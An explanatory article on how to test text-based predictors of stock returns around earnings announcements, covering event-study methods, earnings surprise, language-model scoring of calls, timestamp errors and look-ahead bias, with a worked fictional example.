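# Testing text-based predictors around earnings announcements without mistaking leaked or older information for skill

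## What happens around an earnings announcement and what can pass for predictive skill

An earnings announcement is the first public release of a company's quarterly results, usually in a press release. Companies listed on US exchanges typically make four a year, and these announcements often move their share prices at once. The press release is accompanied by other texts, such as a conference call with analysts, a filing with the regulator and news reports. Researchers in finance and in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use models to turn these texts into numbers or labels, called text signals. They then test whether the signals predict the stock's return, its volatility or changes in analysts' forecasts.

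A text-based predictor can test well around earnings announcements even when its signal contains nothing useful. Understanding how requires knowing the order in which information about a quarter reaches investors. Much of it arrives before the announcement, and some arrives hours or weeks later.

### One quarter, in order

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and write research for investors. They publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share (EPS), its profit divided by the number of shares, and revise them during the quarter. Databases such as the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (IBES) collect these forecasts, and the consensus is the mean or median of those outstanding just before the announcement. Analysts also recommend buying or selling the stock and set target prices for it. A change to a forecast, recommendation or target price before the announcement is called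 a prior analyst action.

Companies also contribute to these expectations. Many publish guidance, a forecast of their own sales or profit, often alongside the previous quarter's results. In the United States, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") generally requires a company to give material information to the public at the same time as to market professionals. One way to comply is to file a Form 8-K, a short report on a current event. Companies have used the form for quarterly sales figures, among other things, according to *How to Read an 8-K*, an investor bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some companies also publish "preliminary" earnings for a quarter that has just ended, which makes part of the earnings announcement public early. According to Deloitte's *Press Releases*, a chapter of guidance for companies, preliminary earnings trigger the same filing duty as final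 results.

A company's share price can also move on other companies' results. Firms in one industry report on different days over several weeks, so weak orders at one chipmaker can push down the shares of another that has yet to report. Koijen and Levy (2026) allow for this in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, where their benchmark is meant to explain how an announcement affects peer firms as well as the announcing firm.

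The company then issues a press release, which contains the figures and management's account of them, with remarks on strategy and the outlook. Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 138,000 releases from 2005 to 2023 for *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns*. The releases averaged about 10,000 characters, and companies issued 97% of them outside regular trading hours, before 9:30 a.m. or from 4:00 p.m. onwards, New York time.

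The earnings call usually follows soon after. Executives read prepared remarks and then take questions from analysts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) reports about 3,000 words of management remarks in an average call on annual results. A call can last about an hour. *When Does "Post-Call" Begin?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's call of 27 July 2021, which has a listed start of 17:00 and a recording that runs to just after 18:00.

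A complete transcript is available only after the call ends and a data vendor has produced it, and the delay is often unknown. Ma and colleagues had no record of when their transcripts became available, so they assumed a delay of fifteen minutes after the end of the audio and then repeated their calculations with delays from zero to two hours.

Regulatory filings can come later than the press release, so the date on an 8-K may be later than the news it contains. Many companies furnish an 8-K with the release attached at the same moment they issue the release, but the rule gives them four business days. The SEC's staff has addressed the case of a company that issues its release after the market closes, holds its call two hours later and cannot furnish the 8-K before the call. That company must also furnish the new figures from the call, which could have been exempt if the 8-K had come first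 and the call had begun within 48 hours of it. Full financial statements appear in the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or the annual report (Form 10-K), which may come weeks later, although Matera notes that companies now commonly file the 10-K within two days of the earnings release.

This part of the sequence may change, because the SEC has proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S in place of the 10-Q (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The proposal had not been adopted by late November 2026, when Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits. Baker McKenzie points out in *United States SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting* (2026) that the proposal does not require any change to earnings releases or guidance, which are largely driven by market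 expectations. Companies that stop filing quarterly reports could therefore continue to announce earnings every quarter.

Finally, analysts publish a burst of reports after the call, and according to Matera, their forecast revisions peak immediately afterward. Researchers can try to predict these later revisions from text, but they have to keep them separate from the revisions analysts made before the release.

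### Measuring the price reaction

The event study is the standard tool for measuring how news affects a share price. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to James Dolley's 1933 study of stock splits, and its modern form to papers from the late 1960s, including Ray Ball and Philip Brown's work on earnings.

The researcher begins by fixing the event date, which is the day on which the market learns the information for the first time, as Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, defines it. Around that date the researcher sets an event window, the span of trading time over which to measure the outcome. The next task is to estimate what the stock would have returned without the news. The usual choice is the market model, a straight-line regression fitted to an earlier stretch of trading days, the estimation window:

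R_it = a_i + b_i R_mt + e_it

Here R_it is the return of stock i on day t, and R_mt is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. The intercept a_i is the stock's average return on days when the index does not move, the slope b_i is its sensitivity to the index, and e_it is the rest of the stock's return that day. MacKinlay mentions 120 days as a possible estimation window and uses 250 in his own example. The estimation window normally ends before the event window starts, because otherwise the model would treat part of the reaction to the news as the stock's normal behaviour.

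With the estimates of a_i and b_i in hand, the abnormal return on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the predicted one:

AR_it = R_it − (a_i + b_i R_mt)

Suppose a stock has an intercept of zero and a slope of 1.2. On a day when the index gains 1% and the stock gains 3%, the model predicts 1.2%, and the abnormal return is 1.8%. For a window of several days, from t1 to t2, the cumulative abnormal return is the sum:

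CAR_i(t1, t2) = AR_i,t1 + … + AR_i,t2

A simpler version, the market-adjusted return, sets the intercept to zero and the slope to one, which means subtracting the index's return from the stock's. More elaborate versions, called factor models, add the returns of other portfolios, such as companies of similar size or in the same industry. MacKinlay found that these additions generally improve event studies little, because the extra factors explain little of the daily movement left after accounting for the market.

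His worked example covers 600 quarterly announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index between 1989 and 1993. He called an announcement good news if earnings beat the mean forecast by more than 2.5% and bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%. On the announcement day, the good-news stocks had an average abnormal return of 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104%. That return is about 9.3 standard errors above zero, far too large for chance. The bad-news stocks had an average abnormal return of -0.679%.

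Over the twenty trading days before the announcement, the good-news stocks had abnormal returns of 1.0%, about as much as on the day itself, and the bad-news stocks had abnormal returns of -0.86%. MacKinlay interprets this as the market gradually learning what was coming. Some of the movement may also reflect how he measured expectations, since he used forecasts from the last month of the quarter and analysts could have updated their views before the announcement. Either way, the price reflected a good part of the news before the company published it. Prices also moved in the same direction the day after the announcement, by 0.25% for good news and 0.20% for bad. MacKinlay says this is probably because some companies announced after the close, so the next day's closing price was the first to include their news.

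The reaction day is the first trading day whose closing price can reflect the announcement. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026) apply the same rule to 8-K filings in *Accounting for News*, using the time the SEC accepted each filing. The announcement return is the abnormal return from the last close before the release to the close of the reaction day. Drift is any abnormal return after that day that continues in the direction of the news.

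### Earnings surprise

A higher profit than last year's need not lift a share price, because investors may have expected a higher one still. Researchers therefore measure the news in the figures against the consensus:

earnings surprise = (reported EPS − consensus EPS) / share price

A company that reports $1.10 a share against a consensus of $1.00, with its shares at $50, has a surprise of 0.002, or 0.2% of the price. Dividing by the price makes companies comparable, since ten cents a share means more for a $5 stock than for a $500 one. The details of the calculation vary. Wu and colleagues use the median of analysts' latest forecasts from the 90 days before the announcement as the consensus, and divide the difference by the share price five trading days before the announcement. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) uses the same formula, including the five-day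 lag.

Announcement-day returns tend to be higher when the earnings surprise is higher, but surprise explains little of their variance. In Wu and colleagues' data, a surprise one standard deviation larger goes with a return about 1.6 percentage points higher, yet surprise explains only 3.3% of the variance. The University of Chicago's *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves* puts the share at about 5%. Koijen and Levy report that the standard benchmark explains 8% once other known predictors are added, and that their best language-model systems, which they ran live on new announcements, explain close to 20%. These figures are not directly comparable because the samples and predictors differ, but all of them leave most of the variance unexplained, which is the reason for looking at the text.

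### How a text becomes a number

The oldest method counts the positive and negative words in a text, using a list of each, and divides the difference by the length of the text. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists for finance in 2011, and researchers still use versions of them. The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it ignores context, so "a smaller loss than feared" adds to the negative count.

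An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wu and colleagues ran press releases through FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text, and obtained 768 numbers for each. They used only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the first quarter of an average release. Wang and colleagues stress that the numbers have no economic meaning of their own. A second model therefore has to connect them to an outcome. Wu and colleagues fitted a regression of announcement returns on the embeddings in one year and used it to score the next year's releases. FinBERT can also work as a ready-made classifier, in which case the signal is the probability that a passage is positive minus the probability that it is negative.

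A researcher can ask a large language model to judge an earnings call directly. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, read each question and answer from a call and label the answer positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The signal for the call is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones, divided by the number of answers. Of 8,610 answers, the model labelled about 49% positive, 48% neutral and under 3% negative, so in practice the signal separates positive answers from neutral ones and barely measures bad news. Koijen and Levy instead give a model the whole transcript and ask for a score between 0 and 1 for the expected market reaction.

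A prompted score is easier to interpret than an embedding but can predict much less well. Matera had a model rate each call from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including sentiment, uncertainty and jargon use. A predictor built on the six ratings performed about 40% as well as one built on the full embeddings.

### A fictional company

Ostrell, a fictional company listed in New York, reports its quarterly results on a Tuesday, five minutes after the market closes.

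| Time (New York) | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:00 | Market closes | 100 |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | Market closes | 102 |
| Tuesday, 16:05 | Ostrell issues its press release | |
| Tuesday, 17:00 | Earnings call begins | |
| Tuesday, 21:00 | Transcript appears | |
| Wednesday, 9:30 | Market opens | 109 |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | Market closes | 108 |

Suppose that a language model reads the transcript and gives it a high score, and that across thousands of similar announcements high scores go with high returns. The model may have picked up something in the managers' words that other investors missed or were slow to use. But a worthless signal can produce the same correlation in five ways:

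1. The researcher may have the wrong event time, so that the measured return includes price moves from before the text existed or misses the reaction altogether.
2. The text may repeat information that was already public, from guidance, a competitor's results or the company's own press release, and that investors had already acted on.
3. Analysts may have changed their forecasts, recommendations or price targets in the same direction before the announcement, so that the signal merely reproduces their work.
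4. The text may reveal the company, the sector or the year, and the model may earn its score by favouring groups of stocks that happened to do well in the sample.
5. The model may have met the outcome in its training data and remember what the stock did.

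## Deciding whether the test is about explaining, forecasting or trading

Researchers use the word "prediction" for three different claims. The first is that the text of a release or call explains the announcement return, meaning the price move that came with it. The second is that text from before the announcement forecasts that return. The third is that the announcement's text forecasts the drift that follows. A text signal can do any one of these without doing the other two. The claim being tested determines which text the model can use and which return it has to match, so it needs to be chosen before the data or the model.

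| Claim | Decision time | Permitted inputs | Outcome window | Suitable metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text explains the announcement return | None, because nobody acts on the score | The release, the call and the earnings surprise, but no text that mentions the price reaction | Last close before the release to the close of the reaction day | R-squared beyond what the surprise explains |
| Earlier text forecasts the announcement return | The last close before the release, or earlier | Past calls and filings, news, competitors' results and analysts' forecasts, all public by the decision time | From the first price at which a trader could buy after the decision to the close of the reaction day | Accuracy against the base rate, or rank correlation |
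| The announcement's text forecasts drift | The close of the reaction day, or later if the text appears later | Everything above, plus the release, the call and the announcement return | From the first price at which a trader could buy after the decision, for days or weeks | Rank correlation |

Ostrell's shares closed at 102 before the release and at 108 on the reaction day, a gain of 5.9%. To explain the gain, the model can score the transcript on Tuesday night or a month later, but it can't use a news story from Wednesday evening, which would probably mention the jump in the shares. To forecast the gain, the model would have to score by Tuesday's close, perhaps using last quarter's call or a competitor's results. A test of drift starts from Wednesday's close of 108.

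Testing on a later period does not turn an explanation into a forecast. Wu and colleagues fitted their model on one year's press releases and scored the next year's. This is good evidence that the link between words and returns is stable, but each score came from a text released at the same time as the news.

The metrics differ because the claims do. R-squared is the share of the variation in returns that a model accounts for:

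R² = 1 − Σ(r_i − r̂_i)² / Σ(r_i − r̄)²

Here r_i is the return at announcement i, r̂_i is the model's value for it, and r̄ is the average return. Accuracy, the share of "up" or "down" calls that are correct, should be compared with a base rate. If 54% of the stocks in a sample rose, a model that always predicts "up" is right 54% of the time, and 55% accuracy is only one percentage point better. Rank correlation, which finance researchers call the information coefficient, measures how consistently stocks with higher scores had higher returns, ideally among companies with the same reaction day. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

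A trading test is a stricter version of either forecast. The researcher has to buy at a price that was available after the decision and report the return after trading costs. Researchers often summarize the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually scaled to a year.

### Explaining announcement returns in real time

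Koijen and Levy built their benchmark to test explanation. They ran the models live because in a backtest a model's training data may include the outcome, and the backtest also uses technology that no investor had at the time. The main results cover 1,849 US announcements from the fourth quarter of 2025. LeCompte (2026) gives this count in *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*, which summarizes their paper.

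Three frontier models scored the calls, and Koijen and Levy then regressed the announcement return on both the earnings surprise and the score. They estimated the coefficients from the same announcements that the regression explains, but this barely inflates R-squared, because with 1,849 observations a worthless extra predictor would add only about 0.05 percentage points.

Adding a model's score to the surprise raised R-squared from about 5% to between 11% and 16%, depending on the model. Koijen and Levy also tried summaries about 28 times shorter than the transcripts, and R-squared was still 11% to 15%. The summaries therefore keep most of the information the models used, which makes it cheaper to experiment with prompts.

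They tried two ways of improving the prompts automatically. The first, GEPA, rewrites a prompt by trial and error and uses past mistakes as feedback. During training it cut the mean squared error of the scores by about 30%, yet it did little for the share of variance explained. The arithmetic shows how both can be true:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a model gives every call a score 0.2 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.2 from every score lowers the mean squared error by 0.04. The scores' correlation with returns stays the same, and so does R-squared, because the regression's intercept already accounts for a constant error. GEPA's prompt is consistent with this kind of correction. It contains instructions to assume that good results are already in the price, to score an ordinary success between 0.40 and 0.60, and to reserve scores above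 0.75 for shocking news. These instructions are useful for a model that scores too high, but most of them do not help it tell one stock from another.

Agentic context engineering (ACE), the other method, builds a rulebook from past successes and errors. Its rules are more specific. Under one rule, a company that is not yet profitable should score between 0.10 and 0.20 if its revenue grows by more than 30% but its losses don't narrow. Another assigns 0.10 to 0.25 when guidance for the next quarter implies that growth will fall by more than half. Rules like these separate companies from each other, and ACE raised R-squared to about 17% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The slides also give a figure of 19% in brackets, which, like the one in the working paper's abstract, probably comes from regressions that include other known predictors.

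The gain over earnings surprise alone is large, and memory of the outcomes cannot explain it. But it comes from a single earnings season, and rules about what investors reward may soon become outdated. More seasons should follow, since Koijen and Levy opened the benchmark to outside entrants with the trading firm Optiver in July 2026. It had more than 40 active submissions within days. The organisers do not appear to have published results from the competition yet.

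### Why a good explanation may earn nothing

Ostrell's transcript appears at 21:00 on Tuesday. The stock opens at 109 in regular trading on Wednesday morning and closes at 108. A model that scores the transcript highly has explained a gain of 5.9%, but a trader who buys at the open because of that score loses 0.9% by the close. The benchmark return starts before the release, so it includes the part of the move that happened before anyone could have read the transcript.

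The explanation can still be useful for purposes other than trading. A company's managers may want to know why the shares fell after record profits, and an economist may want to know how much of the movement in share prices comes from public information about companies. ACE's rules also give researchers specific hypotheses to test on other data.

In *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, Brini (2026) tested how much of the relationship between text and returns remains when the text must come first. Returns were measured from the close of the call date if the call began by 15:00, and from the next trading day's close otherwise. Brini used small language models trained only on calls from before each test year, and compared forecasts with and without the information these models extracted from the call. The forecasts without text used the price reaction to the call, earlier returns and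 company size. Over 52 quarters from 2013 to 2025, their average rank correlation with the next day's return was 0.025. Adding text raised it by 0.012, or about half, a statistically significant increase (t = 3.0).

A rank correlation of 0.037 corresponds to an R-squared of roughly 0.14%, compared with the 17% that ACE reached for explanation. A forecast with a small correlation can still be profitable over thousands of trades, but here adding text did not help. Brini simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling the tenth with the lowest, for one day. The Sharpe ratio before costs was 1.73 without text and 1.67 with it. The strategy broke even at trading costs of 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade without text and 12 with it. Text improved the overall ranking of the stocks but not the selection of the highest and lowest tenths.

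Many trading studies measure the return from the market's open on the reaction day to its close. This window falls between explanation and drift. It is part of the announcement return, but a trader can capture it if the text is available by the open. *Fast Numbers, Slow Language* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 2,468 announcements from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5-mini scored the sentiment of each call, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.11 with returns from the next open (t = 4.04). The earnings surprise had almost no predictive value by then. The paper concludes that algorithms trade on the numbers within minutes, while investors need a night to process the language.

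The timing weakens this conclusion. In the full dataset, 3,314 of 5,428 announcements came before the market opened, at around 7:00. According to the appendix, the trade in these cases begins at 9:30 the same morning, on average 151 minutes after the release. Yu and colleagues say the call starts 30 to 90 minutes after the release, and a call can last an hour. Some calls would therefore have ended just before the open, and their full transcripts would have come later. For those companies, the test may partly measure explanation.

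Brini avoids most of this problem by using only calls that began before 8:30 or from 16:00 onwards. Over the same kind of session, text raised the rank correlation from 0.027 to 0.050. A plain count of positive and negative words did about as well as the language models. The two studies cover different years and average their correlations differently, so timing may not explain the whole gap between 0.050 and 0.11.

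Trading costs matter even more in the open-to-close window, because the position lasts only a day. Yu and colleagues report a total return of 63.6% from 591 trades on call sentiment, which falls to 51.8% after a cost of one basis point each way. The difference equals two basis points on each trade. By the same arithmetic, a cost of 5.4 basis points each way would wipe out the profit.

A forecast of the announcement return itself avoids the problem of late transcripts, but it can use much less information. Wang (2026) tested trading agents in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* and found none that beat buying every stock before its announcement.

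### Whether prices still drift after the announcement

Ray Ball and Philip Brown found in 1968 that returns continued in the direction of earnings news after it was announced, and Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas gave the finding its standard form in 1989. If investors absorbed the news at once, a surprise would move the price on the reaction day but would not predict later abnormal returns. Researchers usually test this by ranking companies by standardised unexpected earnings (SUE), the earnings surprise divided by the standard deviation of analysts' past forecast errors, then buying the top tenth and selling the bottom tenth. Stocks with good surprises outperformed those with bad ones for days or weeks afterwards.

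*A Review of the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (Fink, 2020) classes the drift as an anomaly, a pattern that standard theory does not predict. Bernard and Thomas considered whether investors respond too slowly to the news or whether stocks with good news earn higher returns because they carry extra risk. Both explanations are also possible when a text signal forecasts drift, and a high return alone does not show which is correct.

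It is also unclear how much drift is left. *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (Martineau, 2022) reports that prices now fully reflect the surprise on the announcement date. It finds that large stocks have shown no drift since 2006 and that drift disappeared only recently in microcaps, the smallest listed companies. UCLA Anderson Review links the change to decimal share prices, which made electronic arbitrage more precise, and to a 2005 regulation that sped up high-frequency trading. But it also reports that two papers accepted by journals in 2025 find that drift persists.

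Kettell, McInnis and Zhao (2022), as summarised in Freeport Logbook's *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, offer a different explanation for the decline in drift. They argue that a good quarter has become a weaker sign of another good quarter, so investors have less left to learn after the announcement. Once they controlled for this, the decline was no longer statistically significant. Their argument is compatible with Martineau's evidence that drift has gone, but it makes faster trading a less convincing explanation. In either case, anyone testing a text signal should report results for large companies separately from microcaps, and recent years separately from earlier ones, because an overall average can depend on old data or on stocks that are expensive to trade.

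Text may forecast post-earnings-announcement drift (PEAD) where the earnings figure no longer does. In *PEAD.txt*, Meursault, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a surprise measure, SUE.txt, from the language of earnings calls, without explicitly using reported earnings. The drift that followed these text surprises was larger than the classic drift, and it remained considerable in recent years, when the classic drift was close to zero. They trace the news in the calls to details behind the earnings figure.

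This is some of the best evidence that text forecasts drift, although the signal may still reflect the earnings surprise. The formula leaves that number out, but executives spend much of a call talking about their results, so their words can convey it. The comparison with classic drift eases this concern, because a signal that only repeated the surprise should have faded along with classic drift. Brini, however, found no significant contribution from text over trading days 2 to 61 after the call. The estimate for the main models was positive, at 0.014, but its t-statistic was only 0.9, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

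*Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, from October 2026, tests both explanation and drift, with different results. The signal is the share of sentences in the question-and-answer session that use the passive voice, such as "the forecast was revised". The sample covers 105,642 US calls from 2008 to 2024. Among the fifth of companies with the best earnings surprises, the average announcement return was 4.38% when managers used the passive least and 2.74% when they used it most.

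Over trading days 2 to 61, the initial discount reversed for companies with positive surprises, as if investors had marked the stock down too far. For companies with negative surprises, passive language had no effect on the announcement day, but a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with a return about 0.41 percentage points lower over days 2 to 61. The proposed explanation is that investors focus on the bad figure and overlook the wording.

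The result falls well short of a trading signal. The regressions for days 2 to 61 have R-squared values of at most 0.08%. They also estimate every coefficient from the full sample, so a coefficient that "predicts" a return in 2010 depends partly on calls from 2024. A proper forecast would estimate the coefficients on the early years and apply them unchanged to the later calls. Passive language also loses its average effect in both windows when the regression includes the full sentiment score. The effects that depend on the direction of the surprise come from regressions that control only for whether sentiment was positive or negative, which is a much cruder adjustment.

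### What finance and NLP researchers usually do

The passive-language study follows the conventions of finance. Finance researchers state an economic hypothesis, control for the earnings surprise and for differences between sectors and quarters, and report coefficients with standard errors, often all on one sample. NLP researchers nearly always hold out a test set, but they tend to compare a model with other text models and much less often with what investors already knew.

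Yu and colleagues also note that finance researchers mostly study returns. They buy the stocks with the strongest signals, sell those with the weakest, and report the difference in returns between the two groups. Most of the NLP studies in Yu and colleagues' comparison instead forecast volatility over the 3 to 30 days after the call, and measure mean squared error across all companies. Volatility is the same for a stock that jumps 10% and one that falls 10%, so a model can forecast it well without predicting direction.

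Mean squared error is also a poor guide to returns. If the best available predictor has an R-squared of 3%, a model that predicts the average return for every stock has an error only about 3% larger, even though its predictions give no indication of which stocks will do better.

Leaving out economic controls can be just as misleading. When Brini used call text alone to forecast the next quarter's earnings change, the rank correlation was a respectable 0.101. A forecast using the current earnings change, past returns and company size reached 0.254, and adding the text lowered the correlation to 0.241. Comparing text models only with each other, even on held-out data, would not have revealed this.

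The omissions are common. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from the main machine-learning, data-mining and NLP conferences and one on AI in finance, for the years 2023 to 2025. They looked for discussion of five biases:

- look-ahead bias, the use of information from after the decision time
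- survivorship bias, the omission of companies that failed or left the market
- narrative bias, a persuasive explanation that the evidence does not support
- objective bias, which arises when training rewards confident answers over honest uncertainty
- cost bias, the neglect of trading costs, computing costs and delays

No more than 28% of the 164 papers discussed any one bias. Look-ahead bias came up in 26.8% (about 44 papers) and survivorship bias in 1.2% (two papers). A paper may avoid a bias without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing about it, so these percentages don't measure how many papers are biased. Even so, two papers is very few for a problem as old and familiar in finance as survivorship bias.

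Kong and colleagues propose a pass-or-fail checklist for any claim that a system would work in practice. It includes trading costs and the cost of running the model. It also includes the time the model takes to answer, so that simulated orders are filled at the price after that delay. A study that only explains announcement returns does not need these items, but it still needs a sample that includes companies that later failed and a model that does not already know the outcome. Kong and colleagues advise researchers who cannot get the data a trading claim requires to make a narrower claim.

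## Dating the announcement and choosing the return window

To explain, forecast or trade on a return, researchers need to know when the news came out. A release at 15:55 can move that day's closing price, but one at 16:05 can only move the next trading day's. The databases researchers use often have the time wrong or leave it out, so a text can be matched to the wrong daily return.

### Assigning the reaction day

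The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the time of the press release to the minute, preferably from the newswire that carried it.
2. Convert it to the exchange's local time, allowing for daylight saving. A release stamped 20:05 in Coordinated Universal Time came out at 16:05 in New York if the month was July, but at 15:05 if it was January. Subtracting the same number of hours all year puts some releases on the wrong side of the close.
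3. Assign the reaction day. For a release before the close on a trading day, it is that day. For a release after the close, at a weekend or on a holiday, it is the next trading day. The exchange's own calendar is needed here, because US markets close at 13:00 on a few days each year.
4. Start the return at the last close before the release and end it at the close of the reaction day.
5. Record in separate fields when the call began and ended, when the transcript became available and when the SEC accepted each filing.

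A company that reports on Tuesday evening and one that reports at 7:00 on Wednesday have the same reaction day. A test that ranks companies against others with the same reaction day should put them in the same group.

Ostrell issued its release at 16:05 on Tuesday, so its reaction day is Wednesday. If the market index stayed flat all week, its returns are also its abnormal returns, and the researcher could arrive at any of four numbers:

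| Return measured | Prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar day of the release: Monday's close to Tuesday's close | 100 to 102 | +2.0% |
| Announcement return: Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close | 102 to 108 | +5.9% |
| Day before to day after: Monday's close to Wednesday's close | 100 to 108 | +8.0% |
| Trade on the transcript: Wednesday's open to Wednesday's close | 109 to 108 | -0.9% |

Tuesday's 2.0% return came before the release. A transcript score that is correlated with it has at best picked up the tendency of prices to move in the direction of the news before an announcement, which MacKinlay found in his Dow Jones sample. The 8.0% return combines that earlier movement with the reaction to the release.

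Dating announcements by calendar day distorts tests of drift the most. A researcher who treats Tuesday as the reaction day will start measuring drift at Tuesday's close and count the whole 5.9% announcement return as drift. A signal that only explains the announcement return will then appear to forecast drift.

### Errors in recorded dates and times

Berkman and Truong (2009), in *Event Day 0?*, found that more than 40% of earnings announcements by then came after trading hours, and that price and trading volume jumped one trading day after the date given for them in IBES or Compustat, a database of company accounts. The share has since grown. In a sample of 85,875 announcements from 2006 to 2015, Lyle, Rigsby and colleagues (2018), in *The Speed of the Market Reaction to Pre-Open versus Post-Close Earnings Announcements*, found that 52% came after the close and 48% before the open, excluding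 the few made during trading. Using the calendar date as the reaction day would misdate the reaction for about half of that sample.

Moving every event forward by a day produces the opposite error. EC and MAEC, two earnings-call datasets often used in NLP to forecast volatility, have no field for whether a company reported before the open or after the close. In *Same Company, Same Signal*, Yu, Liu and He (2024) found that earlier studies measured volatility from the following day even when the company reported before the open. The retailer Target, for example, published its results at 8:00 on 15 November 2017. The three-day volatility should have covered 15, 16 and 17 November, but the studies used 16, 17 and 20 November and missed the main reaction. The error changed log volatility from -2.726 to -3.703, so the correct volatility was about 2.7 times the recorded one.

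Yu and colleagues counted 368 pre-open releases in EC, 395 in the 2015 part of MAEC and 584 in the 2016 part. These are 66%, 52% and 42% of the announcements, based on the dataset sizes they list. They report 69%, 64% and 64% and don't explain the difference. Even if the lower percentages are right, many published volatility results use the wrong days. Their replacement dataset, DEC, includes the missing field and covers 1,800 announcements by 90 companies from 2019 to 2023.

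Their charts also show that the average absolute daily return peaks on the first trading day that could reflect the news when the dates are right, and that this peak shrinks or disappears with the original EC and MAEC dates. A researcher can check the dates in any dataset by drawing the same chart, with separate lines for releases before the open, during trading and after the close. If the peak for one group falls a day early or late, the dates for that group are probably wrong. Redating individual announcements to the day with the largest price move would be a mistake, though, because the return being predicted would then determine the window used to measure it.

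A database that records announcement times may record them late. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts’ recommendations informative?*, compared IBES times with three newswire sources for companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2007. They found newswire reports for about 85% of the earnings announcements that IBES placed in trading hours. Of these, 83% had come out earlier than IBES recorded, many of them before the market opened. That share fell over time but was still 67.7% in 2007. Late timestamps on overnight announcements did no harm, since the true time fell in the same overnight period.

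Their results for analysts' recommendations show that a delay of a few hours in IBES's time stamps could lead a researcher to conclude that upgrades had no effect. For upgrades that IBES had stamped late, the average return was -0.07% in the half hour around the recorded time and 1.83% in the half hour around the corrected time.

A late timestamp matters less for daily returns than for intraday prices. If a 7:00 release is stamped 10:30, the reaction day is still the same. The day changes only if the delay runs past a market close, as when a 15:40 release is stamped 16:20. But a test that uses intraday prices needs the true release time, because the 10:30 stamp makes the opening price look as if it came before the news when it already reflects it.

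The usual remedy is to compare several sources. deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, used Compustat, IBES, the news database RavenPack and the events calendar Wall Street Horizon. Roughly 10% of dates differed between databases, as did 2% to 22% of times, depending on the sample. They kept an announcement only if two sources agreed on whether it came before, during or after trading hours, which removed 41,379 of 192,485 observations. They also found an unusual number of IBES times at exactly midnight and treated these as missing. A midnight stamp on Tuesday, if taken literally, would place Ostrell's release before Tuesday's open and give the researcher the 2.0% return.

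Bochkay, Markov and colleagues (2022), in *The Roles of Data Providers and Analysts*, instead used the earliest time from any of their sources. IBES was late for about 36% of the announcements they could compare. Their rule keeps more of the sample, but a single premature timestamp, perhaps from an article previewing the results, can misdate an announcement. Requiring sources to agree protects against that, but not against errors that databases share. For example, before 1990, IBES and Compustat often both gave the date The Wall Street Journal printed the results, usually the day after the release. A reasonable compromise is to use the earliest timestamp and check by hand any announcement whose sources imply different reaction days.

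### When the reported earnings reached the database

The earnings surprise needs its own timestamp because reported earnings enter IBES after the press release. Across 142,915 announcements from 2005 to 2019, Bochkay and colleagues found a median delay of 46 minutes and a mean of 543 minutes, or about nine hours. A trading test that uses the IBES figure has to start its return window after the figure entered IBES, unless the researcher can show that a trader could have calculated the same number from the release.

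Some older figures were also delayed. Until September 2009, if a release contained unexpected gains or charges, Thomson Reuters, which ran IBES, held back the company's earnings until it saw whether analysts included these items. When it stopped doing so, the average delay for announcements likely to contain such items fell from around 2,800 minutes, nearly two days, to under 200.

Fifth Third Bank's results for the third quarter of 2016 show how the policy could change the size of the surprise. Analysts expected $0.40 a share. The bank reported $0.65, including unexpected gains of $0.22. IBES left out the gains and recorded $0.43, a surprise of three cents. Under the old policy, it would have waited to see which figure most brokers adopted and then recorded $0.65, a surprise of 25 cents. An earnings surprise from before October 2009 can therefore depend on reports that analysts wrote after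 the announcement, which is look-ahead bias even if every date is right.

### Dating filings, calls and transcripts

The rest of the quarter's information follows the press release at very uneven intervals. An earlier working paper by Bochkay, Markov and colleagues (2018), *Street Earnings Activation Delay*, gives the delays for 67,908 announcements from 2006 to 2015:

| Event | Median minutes after the release | Mean minutes after the release |
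|---|---|---|
| Company files the 8-K | 34 | 353 |
| Reported earnings enter IBES | 44 | 594 |
| Call takes place | 121 | 323 |
| Analysts revise their forecasts | 1,235 | 1,549 |

The means for the first three are hours longer than the medians because some delays are very long. A researcher who assumes a typical delay for every company will treat some texts as available to the model before they existed.

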